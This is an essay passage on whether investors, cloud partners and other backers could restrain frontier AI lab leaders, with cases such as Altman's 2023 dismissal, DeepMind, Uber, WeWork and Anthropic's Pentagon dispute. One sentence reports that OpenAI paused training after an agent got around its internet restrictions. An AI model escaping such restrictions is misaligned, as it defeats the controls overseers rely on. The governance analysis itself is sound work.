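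Investors with broad portfolios have a reason to care about a leader's conduct long before he could defy a court. He might ruin competing labs, cause an accident or provoke governments into strict regulation, any of which would reduce the value of their holdings. The prospect of regulation already moves prices. Business Today reports that expectations of tighter rules on data centres drove a sell-off shortly before Anthropic's listing. But useful rules can also lower prices, so a broad investor might lobby against regulation instead of restraining the lab's leader.

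### How incentives differ between backers

Suppose a bid for dominance tripled the value of the leader's lab, made its competitors worthless and took 3% off the value of everything else. An investor in the lab would gain or lose depending on what else it owned.

| Investor's holdings | Gain on the leader's lab | Loss on a rival lab | Loss on everything else | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5bn in the leader's lab | $10bn | None | None | Gains $10bn |
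| $5bn in each of two labs | $10bn | $5bn | None | Gains $5bn |
| $5bn in each of two labs and $500bn elsewhere | $10bn | $5bn | $15bn | Loses $10bn |

In this example, owning two labs isn't enough to make an investor oppose the bid, because the winning lab gains more than the losing lab was worth. An investor with $500 billion in other assets would oppose the bid if it reduced the value of those assets by more than 1%.

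Economists use the term common ownership when the same investors hold shares in competing companies. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu (2018) estimated that it raised American air fares by 3% to 7% on the average route, perhaps because managers competed less hard against companies that their own shareholders also owned. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone (2022) re-examined the airline evidence and found no effect from who owned the airlines. They attributed the link with fares to the airlines' market shares, which were part of the measure of common ownership.

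An owner can restrain a leader only by influencing managers, and the airline dispute over whether common owners do so is unsettled. Madison Condon, a law professor, argued in 2020 that large diversified investors should press oil companies to cut emissions, even if doing so lowers those companies' profits, because climate change damages the investors' other holdings. The same reasoning would lead a pension fund to restrain a lab's leader.

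Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst pointed out a weakness in relying on index funds, which buy shares in nearly every listed company. A fund's customers own its assets, while its manager earns only a small fee. If the investor in the last row were an index fund charging 0.05% a year, preventing the $10 billion loss would earn its manager $5 million a year. That might not be worth a public fight with a famous chief executive, especially if other companies that employ the manager sided with the executive.

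Google, one of Anthropic's cloud partners, could recover some of its losses from restraining Anthropic because it owns a competing lab. Its Anthropic shares were worth about $147 billion at the offer price, so it would lose about $73.5 billion if restraint halved their value. If Google's parent, Alphabet, is worth $4 trillion, it would offset that loss if customers switching to Google's models raised its value by less than 2%. Google could therefore profit from restraining a leader who had done nothing wrong.

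Google also has a large financial stake in Anthropic's growth. In April 2026 it committed up to $40 billion more to the company, of which $30 billion depends on milestones, according to Nolan. Amazon has no frontier model as strong as Google's, so it would probably win fewer of the customers who left Anthropic and be slower to act.

Nvidia and other chipmakers do best when several labs compete for their chips, because a single dominant lab could demand lower prices or design its own. They also lose when the industry spends less. When doubts about OpenAI's revenue spread in October 2026, Nvidia's shares fell 2.9% in a day, AMD's 3.9% and Micron's 4.8%, against 1.3% for the Nasdaq Composite index, according to Asianet Newsable's *Stocktwits AI Roundup*. A chipmaker might accept action against one lab's leader if other labs bought the spare chips, but it would be more likely to resist a pause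 that covered every lab.

A lender has less to gain from a lab's dominance than a shareholder does, because it can collect only its loan and the interest. Lenders also tend to insist on more protection. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), an opinion article from Singapore, notes that a lender can negotiate reporting duties and vetoes that an ordinary Anthropic shareholder doesn't get. But a lender worries mainly about default, and a lab that dominated its market could easily pay its debts.

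SoftBank is in the opposite position because it has borrowed to own shares. In September 2026 it borrowed another $11.87 billion for its investment in OpenAI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*. If OpenAI's value fell, SoftBank would still owe the money, so it would have a strong reason to oppose any restraint that frightened other investors, even if it privately shared their concerns.

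A venture fund expects most of its investments to disappoint and relies on a few enormous successes, which makes it tolerant of risk. It also plans to sell its shares, which early investors can typically do about six months after a company goes public. If the chance of a disaster were 5% a year, a fund that sold after six months would face about a 2.5% chance of still owning the shares when it happened, compared with 64% for a pension fund that held them for 20 years. The venture fund might know the founders well enough to notice trouble, but during those six months it would have a strong incentive to keep quiet to protect the share price.

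Government-owned funds may want something other than money. In his July 2025 memo to staff, Amodei estimated that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) reports that he wanted the Gulf states' stakes to be "purely financial" but feared that the largest sums might come only if Anthropic agreed to other things. He described a race to the bottom in which labs gained an advantage by moving closer to the region's governments.

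The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* also quotes Amodei's remark in the memo that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" is a difficult principle for a business. Amodei was trying to persuade doubtful employees, so he had reason to present the money as necessary. The memo is good evidence that a lab's leader expected state investors to seek influence, but it doesn't show that any fund has used its stake to do so.

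A Gulf government would probably want chips, data centres on its own soil and reliable access to the best models. It might try to restrain a leader who threatened to cut off that access. It might equally support a leader's bid for dominance if offered a share of the power. Norway's sovereign fund, which manages about $2.2 trillion, behaves much more like a large pension fund and publishes its votes. Because it owns shares in thousands of companies, it would bear much of the damage if a leader escaped control.

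A lab could also raise money in ways that gave investors less reason to welcome dominance. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* discusses bonds that a company doesn't have to repay if it meets its social goals, and cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon their mission. In both cases, the other shareholders would lose money if the lab dropped its commitments, so they would have a reason to object. According to the chapter, such debt would probably attract few investors. Nor would it restrain a leader who could already ignore the courts.

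### How investors have behaved

Tesla's shareholders voted in November 2025 on a pay plan that could give Elon Musk up to $1 trillion in shares. Tesla isn't a frontier lab under the definition used here, but its shareholders had to decide unusually directly how much control a chief executive focused on AI should have. In the weeks before the vote, Musk told them that he didn't want to build a "robot army" and then be "ousted". Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025) reports that he wanted enough votes to sway the company's decisions, but accepted that shareholders should still be able to dismiss him if he went "insane".

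About 75% of the votes at Tesla supported Elon Musk's $1 trillion pay plan. The plan could raise his stake from about 13% to 25% over ten years, according to *Tesla shareholders approve $1 trillion pay package for Elon Musk* (Jacobs, 2025), though *Elon Musk defends $1 trillion pay package* (Fore, 2025) gives a maximum of nearly 29%. Musk could vote his own shares, but if they made up a sixth of the votes cast, about 70% of the other votes also supported the plan.

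Shareholders could have had several reasons for this besides a wish to empower him:

- Musk receives the shares only if Tesla meets very demanding targets, and the full award requires its market value to rise from about $1.5 trillion to $8.5 trillion.
- He had said in 2024 that without about a quarter of the votes he would prefer to build AI and robots outside Tesla, so shareholders may have been paying to keep him.
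- A small shareholder had almost no chance of deciding the result. Hart and Zingales argue that such shareholders feel little responsibility for the outcome and simply choose what pays.

The investors who opposed Musk's pay plan objected mainly to its size. They included Norway's fund and CalPERS, the largest American public pension fund, according to HotHardware's *Tesla Investors Back Elon Musk's Path To Becoming First Trillionaire*. A year later, Norway's fund said it would vote against Musk's pay again but for his re-election as a director, TMTPost's *挪威主权财富基金将再次投票反对马斯克天价薪酬方案* reported. On 3 December 2026, Musk won 95.6% of the votes cast for or against him, according to Tesla Mag's *95,6 % pour Elon Musk, 75,6 % pour Robyn Denholm*. Even investors who object to his pay seem to want him in charge.

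Tesla's shareholders still have some interest in control, though. At the 2025 meeting, 54% of the votes cast favoured electing every director each year, which would make the board quicker to replace. Tesla didn't adopt the change because its rules require the support of two-thirds of all shares, according to UA.News' *Tesla shareholders vote on re-election of chair Denholm*.

Tesla and SpaceX are negotiating a merger by share exchange, which Tesla's shareholders would have to approve. Those shareholders can still vote Musk off Tesla's board. If they received SpaceX's ordinary shares under its present rules, they would own part of a company that can't remove him without his agreement. The terms aren't public, but a vote to accept that exchange would show much more strongly that investors don't mind a leader they can't dismiss than the vote on Musk's pay did.

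Buyers of Anthropic's shares have already accepted founder control. *Anthropic's IPO attracts $120 billion in retail demand, surpassing SpaceX* reports, citing a person who spoke to Hughes, that institutions ordered more than $500 billion of stock and individuals ordered $115 billion to $120 billion. Together, these orders were more than six times the $93.5 billion of stock that the company and its founders sold. Most of the shares went to sovereign funds and long-term investors.

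Orders exaggerate demand when buyers know they will get only part of what they ask for. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed* reports that bankers warned some investors to expect small allocations, and that some investors were offering part of theirs to other buyers. According to The Business Times, the shares on offer were only about 6% of the company, so scarcity may also have added to the oversubscription.

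Some buyers wanted compensation for having so little say. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University who values companies, called Anthropic's share structure "deviously self-serving" and asked for a much larger discount. Others may have liked founder control. The Business Times notes that it lets Amodei refuse the Pentagon's demands, and an investor who trusts him might value that more than a vote. The listing shows that, at the right price, investors will buy shares in a company whose leader they can't remove, but not how they would react if he misused his position.

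No large backer is publicly known to have withdrawn money or called for a new chief executive because OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in August and September 2026. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India.

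Share prices reacted more clearly to the prospect of a general slowdown. On Saturday 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed. The following Monday SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% as investors sold AI stocks, according to Stanciuc. SoftBank still obtained its $11.87 billion loan, more than the $10 billion it had sought.

SoftBank's debts make its shares unusually sensitive to bad news. The shares fell by as much as 10% on 4 December after a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about 20% below an internal target, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. Shareholders seem to have treated a call for caution much like disappointing sales. But they may also have feared new regulation, or taken Amodei's warning as a sign that the technology was more dangerous than they had thought. The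 lenders had probably been negotiating for weeks and may have had security for their loan, so their decision is weak evidence of what they thought of a slowdown.

Within days of its September pause, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in new money, and investors eagerly bought Anthropic's shares two months after its chief executive had called for a slowdown. Caution evidently didn't make either company impossible to fund. But these leaders chose to slow down themselves, and it is much easier for a backer to tolerate a cautious chief executive than to confront a reckless one who is making it money.

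### The danger of a powerful backer

A backer with enough power to stop a lab's leader might use that power to seek dominance itself. Google already has a frontier lab and its own chips and data centres. If it could also direct Anthropic, Larry Page and Sergey Brin would have ultimate control over two of the world's leading labs. Microsoft could pose a similar risk because it has a licence to OpenAI's models and the computers to run them. Giving backers more power over the labs would therefore shift part of the problem from the labs' leaders to the backers' own leaders.

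Some critics also object to leaving the power to restrain a leader with directors who don't answer to investors. In a 2026 paper, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School compare OpenAI and Anthropic with the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's. At all three, investors supplied capital but didn't get the final say on how managers balanced the mission against profit. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of 'self-appointed mission guardians'* (2026) summarises their warning that unelected directors can override shareholders' interests. Someone has to be able to stop a leader, but anyone with that power could abuse it or fail to use it.

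Sharing the power to halt a lab's most dangerous work among several backers may be safer than giving it to one. Suppose each backer, independently, has a 5% chance of abusing the power and a 20% chance of using it when it should. If four backers shared the power and any two could trigger it together, the chance of abuse would fall to 1.4%, while the chance of proper use would fall only to 18%.

This arrangement works only if Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia decide independently. They are exposed to the same markets and the same government, so they may all be greedy or frightened at once. Competition law could also block the arrangement, so a government or a court might have to approve it first.

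A backer that can only stop a model from running also gains much less power than one that can run it. Amazon could cut off some of Anthropic's computing power without being able to use Anthropic's AI to seek dominance itself, whereas a licence that covered OpenAI's unreleased models would give Microsoft the models that a leader seeking dominance would want. Backers would be a safer check on lab leaders if they had more ways to halt a lab's work and less access to its strongest models.

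## What happened when backers and leaders clashed

The best-documented clash at a frontier lab is Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in November 2023. Elon Musk later sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft, and the case, *Musk v. Altman*, went to trial in California in spring 2026. It made public the messages that Altman and Microsoft's executives exchanged in the five days after his dismissal, and several of the people involved testified under oath.

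### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit then controlled the whole company, and four of its six directors wanted Altman out: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. Sutskever had written the other three a report accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). Toner testified that there was no single cause, and that the directors objected to Altman's lack of candour and his resistance to their oversight, as Fortune (2026) reported. A year earlier, she and McCauley had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, according to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the case.

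At noon Pacific time on Friday 17 November, the directors told Altman they had dismissed him. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board. Mira Murati, their choice as interim chief executive, had phoned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard. Brockman resigned within hours, as did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a few other researchers. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too.

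On Saturday morning Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, texted Altman that he had an idea. By evening Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ OpenAI's staff. Microsoft estimated that hiring them would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the OpenAI shares they would give up. OpenAI had about 770 employees, so this came to about $32 million each.

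OpenAI's other investors spent the weekend pressing the board to take Altman back. Thrive Capital, the largest investor after Microsoft, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares. It hadn't yet sent the money, and it told OpenAI that Altman's departure would affect its actions, according to NDTV. The planned price valued OpenAI at $86 billion. *OpenAI’s venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023) reported that a sale in April had valued the company at $29 billion. Employees therefore stood to sell at about three times April's valuation, but perhaps only if Altman returned.

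The directors didn't give way, and on Sunday night they named Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as the new interim chief executive. Just before midnight Nadella announced that Microsoft was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI lab, and that it was also hiring colleagues who wanted to join them.

By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signatories said Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone, Windows Central reported. Sutskever signed the letter and apologised for his part in dismissing Altman. He later testified that he changed sides because he feared the dismissal would destroy the company.

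Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still held out. Venture investors considered suing them, although Mathews notes that the investors had little leverage and no control. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, expected a legal battle of several months if D'Angelo didn't change his mind, according to Bloomberg News' *OpenAI Investors, Led by Thrive, Angle to Bring Back Altman*. Microsoft indicated that it would accept Altman's return to OpenAI if the board resigned and the company changed its governance to prevent a repeat.

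On Tuesday Altman and Microsoft's executives texted about possible new directors. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that he objected because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, was "too risky". Altman asked whether Microsoft would accept Summers, and Nadella asked for Summers's phone number.

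OpenAI announced Altman's return that night. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair of the new board, which also included Summers and D'Angelo. *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023) called the changes a "first essential step" towards better governance. Thrive went ahead with the share purchase.

### Whether Microsoft or the staff brought Altman back

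The best evidence that Microsoft was decisive is Toner's testimony that its offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus" for the directors. She said the offer made the employees' threat to leave much more credible and gave Altman more leverage (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). The order of events supports her account, since Microsoft had its subsidiary ready two days before the letter, and the letter relied on it.

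Microsoft also helped choose OpenAI's new board. Nadella testified that Altman's side had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them, according to GeekWire. But the two candidates he opposed didn't join the board, and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom he suggested, became a director the following March. Summers's appointment shows that Microsoft didn't get everything it wanted.

There is a case that pressure from employees mattered more than pressure from investors or Microsoft. Pachocki and others resigned on Friday evening, before Microsoft had offered anything, and many more were ready to follow. The investors' weekend campaign failed, since the directors responded to it by hiring Shear. Employees could also have found work without Microsoft, because Salesforce's head, Marc Benioff, publicly offered to match their salaries and rivals were already recruiting them.

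Nadella's account fits this reading. He said he made the offer because he expected many employees to leave and didn't want them to go to Google or start a new company. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he testified, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. Both witnesses had reasons to give the accounts they did. Microsoft was a defendant accused of taking over a charity, so it helped Nadella to play down his influence. Toner's board had misjudged its own staff, and pressure from Microsoft makes that mistake look smaller.

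The pressure on the directors probably came from the employees' threat to leave, which Microsoft made believable by offering to hire them. Staff who scattered among a dozen employers would have lost their unsold shares and broken up their teams, so the directors might have doubted that 747 people would go. Microsoft could keep them together, match what they were giving up and let them continue with OpenAI's technology, which it had already licensed. But its offer would have had little effect if only Altman and Brockman had wanted to accept it. The venture investors mattered less, although the money Thrive had not yet paid for employees' shares gave staff a personal reason to want Altman back.

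On either reading, the board restrained the chief executive and the backers helped undo that. Microsoft's method, offering jobs to people who admired Altman, also works only to protect a leader. It would have achieved nothing if Microsoft had wanted him out and the board had wanted to keep him.

Microsoft chose its side knowing very little about why the board had acted. Nadella said he never got a specific explanation for the dismissal beyond the board's public statement about candour, and he called the board's conduct "amateur city". He had only that one vague sentence to weigh against the risk to a $13 billion investment. He might have acted no differently if the directors had shown him Sutskever's report, but a board that dismisses a leader for something much worse would be wise to have its evidence ready for the company's backers on the same day.

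Microsoft's funding had influenced OpenAI long before the crisis. Murati said in a deposition that in 2022 Altman told her OpenAI had to reach $100 million in revenue to keep receiving Microsoft's investments. GeekWire describes no exchange in which Microsoft pressed Altman to be more open with his board.

In a 2024 podcast that Musk's lawyer played in court, Altman said the board had been legally able to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*, adds that, in response to OpenAI's lawyer, Altman then clarified that the outgoing board had technically rehired him and appointed its own successors.

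### Musk's break with OpenAI and his lawsuit

Musk had clashed with OpenAI's leaders when he was a backer. He gave the nonprofit about $38 million in its early years. In 2017 its founders concluded that they needed far more computing power than donations could buy and discussed creating a for-profit company. Sutskever testified that Musk didn't object to the idea but insisted on control and most of the economic stake. The others refused, and Musk left the board in early 2018.

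Altman testified that Musk never delivered on a $1 billion pledge and that his departure left OpenAI with few options. OpenAI created its for-profit arm without him in 2019 and raised $1 billion from Microsoft that July. By refusing to pay, Musk hurt the lab for a while but lost all his influence over it.

Microsoft had also turned OpenAI down once, in August 2017, when Altman asked it for a huge amount of computing power to train an AI to play the video game Dota 2. Jason Zander, a Microsoft executive, told Nadella that the cost made the deal "a non-starter". OpenAI took the project to Google instead. Microsoft refused because of the cost, but the result would have been the same if it had refused out of concern about Altman.

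Musk sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose to enrich its leaders and that Microsoft had helped. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury took about two hours to find that he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding. The jurors therefore did not decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach of trust, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported. Musk promised to appeal, according to PBS.

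The court therefore made no finding on how much power Microsoft had over OpenAI. The testimony is still valuable because witnesses risk punishment if they lie, but Musk's lawyers chose many of the documents to support his case. The lawsuit was slow and failed to restrain the lab's leader. OpenAI completed its restructuring while the case was waiting for trial.

### Google's refusal to let DeepMind go

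Google had a much easier time restraining DeepMind's leaders because it owned the whole company. It bought the London lab in 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's founders worried about one corporation controlling very powerful AI and spent years trying to negotiate a separate legal structure, such as one that nonprofits use. *1843* magazine reported in 2019 that the sale included an agreement giving an ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built, but neither company published the agreement's terms.

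In May 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had ended the talks. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had told staff in April that the attempt to gain more autonomy was over. A board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group.

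Google owned DeepMind, so it could block a change to the lab's legal form by refusing to agree to it. DeepMind also depended on its owner for money. It lost £477 million in 2019, the year Alphabet, Google's parent, wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. DeepMind's founders could have resigned and started again elsewhere, but they would have left behind their models, Google's computers and probably many of their colleagues.

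Google's refusal to let DeepMind become independent is the clearest case of a backer restraining the leaders of a frontier lab, but it is harder to say whether the refusal made anyone safer. An independent DeepMind might have escaped commercial pressure, or it might have given Hassabis and his co-founders more power with nobody above them. Google's decision kept the lab under Alphabet's control, and so ultimately under Larry Page and Sergey Brin.

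### How investors removed the founders of Uber and WeWork

Outside AI, investors have forced out famous founders who seemed secure in their jobs. Travis Kalanick resigned as chief executive of Uber, the ride-hailing company, on 20 June 2017. Earlier that day, two partners from Benchmark, a venture firm with a seat on Uber's board, had brought him a letter from five investors asking him to leave. According to the *New York Times*, the five held more than a quarter of Uber's shares and about 40% of its votes.

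Forty per cent wasn't enough to defeat Kalanick, and he and his allies may have had the votes to resist. But he had been through four months of scandal. In February a former engineer, Susan Fowler, wrote that Uber's managers had ignored her complaints of sexual harassment. The same month Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, accused Uber of using stolen technology. A week before he resigned, Kalanick went on leave, the same day Uber published the recommendations of an outside inquiry into its culture.

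Uber lost about $700 million in the first quarter of 2017 and ended it with about $7.2 billion in cash, enough to cover two and a half years of losses at that rate. The investors' pressure worked because they held a lot of votes, acted together and could point to a scandal that was already public.

Kalanick also had less support from his staff than Altman. More than 1,000 of Uber's 12,000-plus employees signed a petition asking for his return, while 97% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter for Altman. OpenAI's board had little choice when it faced losing nearly all of the company's staff, whereas Uber could have replaced every employee who signed.

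Investors forced Kalanick out as chief executive in a day, but he kept power over the company. He stayed on the board by appointing himself to one of three seats that Uber had added in 2016, and in August Benchmark sued him over his right to fill them. The fight ended in January 2018, seven months after he lost his job, when SoftBank invested in Uber and the company took away the extra votes attached to some of its shares. Until then, Uber's rules might have let him return as chief executive.

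WeWork's investors had more power than its founder, Adam Neumann, even though he controlled a majority of the votes. The company signed multi-year leases on office buildings and rented out desks by the month. When it applied to go public in August 2019, Neumann's control came from shares that carried 20 votes each. SoftBank had bought shares that January at a valuation of $47 billion. The prospectus showed a loss of $1.9 billion in 2018 and business dealings between Neumann and the company. After public investors read it, Neumann's bankers were discussing a valuation as low as $10 billion by mid-September.

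WeWork needed the listing to survive. Its banks had promised a $6 billion loan if it raised at least $3 billion by selling shares. SoftBank and some of the directors wanted Neumann to go. He could have used his votes to replace the directors, but on 24 September he resigned as chief executive and reportedly voted for his own removal. A month later, with WeWork close to running out of cash, SoftBank agreed to a rescue that gave it control. Neumann left the board with a package worth up to $1.7 billion.

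Neumann had enough votes to choose WeWork's directors, but the company still needed money to pay its rent. His own wealth was in WeWork shares, so he would have ruined himself by staying. SoftBank could then pay him to leave, which works on a founder who mainly wants to be rich but wouldn't work on a leader who expected to control something worth far more than any payment.

Anthropic's founders have voting power like Neumann's, but their company has enough cash to last for years. OpenAI resembles WeWork more closely because it relies on new funding. But WeWork's backers acted after its value had fallen by about three-quarters in a few weeks, and in November 2026 investors still valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion.

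### How often investors replace founders

Uber and WeWork are famous partly because their founders were so powerful. In ordinary start-ups, founders often lose their jobs. In a 2003 paper on 202 internet companies, Noam Wasserman, then at Harvard Business School, found that a founder was more likely to lose the chief executive's job after the company finished its first product and after each new round of funding. In a later study of 212 American start-ups, he found that half of the founders were no longer chief executive by the time their companies were three years old.

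Wasserman called this a paradox because founders' success led to their replacement. It seems to conflict with Kaplan and Strömberg's finding that investors give up control when a company does well, but the outcome depends on how the company succeeds. Founders who build a product and then raise money to sell it have to give investors more shares and board seats, which founders can avoid if their company funds itself.

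Kaplan and Strömberg's 2003 paper also shows why an investor usually needs support from others to remove a founder. It covers 213 investments by 14 venture firms in 119 companies. The investors controlled the board in about a quarter of cases, and the founders controlled it less often. In about 60%, neither side had a majority, so an investor who wanted to dismiss a founder had to persuade directors whom both sides had accepted.

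Brian Broughman and Jesse Fried (2020) asked how many founders still control their companies after a listing. They looked at about 18,000 start-ups. Of those that went public, 60% had already replaced the founder as chief executive. Only half of the remaining founders kept the job for another three years, which leaves about one in five of all the founders whose companies listed:

40% × 50% = 20%

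Most start-ups never go public. When founders first took venture money, they had only a 0.4% chance of later having real control of a public company for three years.

These figures would badly overstate the danger to Dario Amodei or Altman. Most of the founders in the studies ran small companies that investors could easily hand to an experienced manager, and those founders had little voting power left by the time their companies went public. Amodei took Anthropic public while he and his co-founders held 50.1% of the general vote. OpenAI's investors can't appoint directors. Wasserman, like Kaplan and Strömberg, studied companies from around the time of the dot-com boom, when founders could less often demand shares with extra votes.

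A venture firm that replaces a founder risks only its investment, but a cloud partner such as Amazon could also lose one of its largest customers. The studies count both founders who wanted to leave and those whom investors pushed out, so the share of forced departures is lower than the totals suggest. Still, they show that investors will replace a chief executive when they have the votes and think someone else would make them more money.

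### Doubts about Altman in 2026

In the spring of 2026, some of OpenAI's shareholders privately questioned whether Altman should lead the company through its planned listing and suggested Taylor, the board's chair, as a possible successor, according to an April report from the *Wall Street Journal* carried by Mint. The largest investors and OpenAI's own executives said they supported Altman, and Taylor called him "uniquely qualified".

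The doubts were about focus and conflicts of interest. Altman is one of the largest investors in Helion, a company trying to generate power by nuclear fusion. He had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in it at a valuation of around $35 billion, more than six times the valuation at which investors had bought in in January 2025. OpenAI refused after some employees questioned the technology, but it agreed to an option on a large amount of Helion's future electricity. Thrive, which had campaigned for Altman's return in 2023, was due to lead a smaller funding round for Helion instead.

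OpenAI restrained its chief executive, Sam Altman, over Helion without any known pressure from its backers, and one of them, Thrive, was ready to fund Helion anyway. Thrive may simply have liked the investment at the lower price of $15 billion. But an investor with money in both OpenAI and Altman's private companies has an extra reason to stay on good terms with him.

The shareholders' idea doesn't seem to have gone any further. By July OpenAI had added the chief executive of Nubank and Robin Vince, the chief executive of Bank of New York Mellon, to its board and put Vince in charge of the audit committee, according to Asianet Newsable. Taylor was still the chair, and Altman still led OpenAI in September.

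The unhappy shareholders could not force OpenAI to act on their complaints. They don't choose the directors, the larger investors didn't join them, and OpenAI wasn't about to run out of money. The new audit chair might make deals like the Helion proposal harder, but OpenAI described the appointments as preparation for a listing, so they are weak evidence that the complaints had any effect.

### Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department

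Early in 2026 Anthropic's backers faced a different problem when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defied the US government. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, wanted the military to be free to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused to drop the company's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that fire without human control. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. Hegseth said that he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that military contractors could no longer do business with it.

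Amazon, Google and Microsoft are military contractors. Following Hegseth's statement literally would have required them to stop selling computing power to Anthropic. The formal order was narrower, and all three said they would continue to offer Claude to customers for work unconnected with the department.

Reuters reported in early March that some investors were urging Anthropic to calm the dispute. Amodei discussed it with Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, and the venture firms Lightspeed and ICONIQ also contacted Anthropic's executives. None of them is publicly known to have threatened to withhold money or computing power. Anthropic sued the government on 9 March. Microsoft filed a brief supporting Anthropic's request to block the measures, and Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked them later that month. An appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order in April.

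Amodei kept both limits. In September the defence department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Anthropic's backers had meanwhile deepened their commitment, and Google promised up to $40 billion more in April. The investors' advice doesn't count as restraint, because Amodei didn't change his position on the point in dispute.

Backers had little reason to push harder. Anthropic's contract with the department was worth up to $200 million, which was tiny compared with its other sales, and the cloud companies' lawyers had found a way to keep both Anthropic and the department as customers. Microsoft and Amazon would also be in danger if the government could make a supplier cut off an AI company at will. A broader order that cost the two companies their own military contracts would have given them much more reason to push.

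Amodei was trying to limit how a government used AI, so it isn't clear that backers should have restrained him. If Amazon had forced him to give in, it would have removed a check on state power. The dispute shows that backers can tell a chief executive they disagree with him over a serious political risk and still leave the decision to him.

### What decided the outcomes

| Condition | Where backers had it | Where they didn't |
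|---|---|---|
| Ownership or a large block of votes | DeepMind (all of it), Uber (about 40% of votes) | WeWork (Neumann had a majority), OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Seats on the board | Uber, WeWork; investors chose one director at Anthropic | OpenAI |
| A company about to run out of money | WeWork | Uber, OpenAI in 2026, Anthropic |
| A scandal the public understood | Uber, WeWork | DeepMind, OpenAI in 2023 |
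| Staff who would accept a new leader | Uber, for the most part | OpenAI in 2023 |

Backers got their way at DeepMind, Uber and WeWork, and each time they had either a large share of the votes or money the company couldn't do without. That was enough for Google, which owned DeepMind outright. The investors in Uber and WeWork couldn't simply outvote the founders, so they also needed the founders' reputations to collapse. Board seats helped them organise, but WeWork's directors could have lost theirs if its founder, Adam Neumann, had fought.

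Backers of OpenAI and Anthropic lacked the votes, and neither company was desperate for cash. Microsoft had great influence in November 2023, but because OpenAI's employees wanted the same thing it did. The staff would oppose a backer that tried to remove a popular and successful chief executive, and in no case here did a backer win that fight without owning the company.

Six or seven well-known disputes are too few to establish a rule. They also leave out any private ones in which a leader gave up a plan after a call from an investor, so backers may be stronger than the public cases suggest.

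None of these disputes involved a bid for dominance. Kalanick and Neumann could not have ignored a court, and they needed thousands of people to keep working for them. Altman's directors accused him of dishonesty, not of trying to seize power. Investors might react very differently to a threat against the courts that protect their property than to a scandal or a falling share price, but there is no past case to judge by.

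OpenAI's staff could bring Altman back by threatening to leave because the company was worth very little without them. If AI systems did most of a lab's work, such a threat would not reinstate a dismissed leader or stop a dangerous one. An offer to hire the staff, like Microsoft's, would then matter much less than control of the models and the machines that run them.
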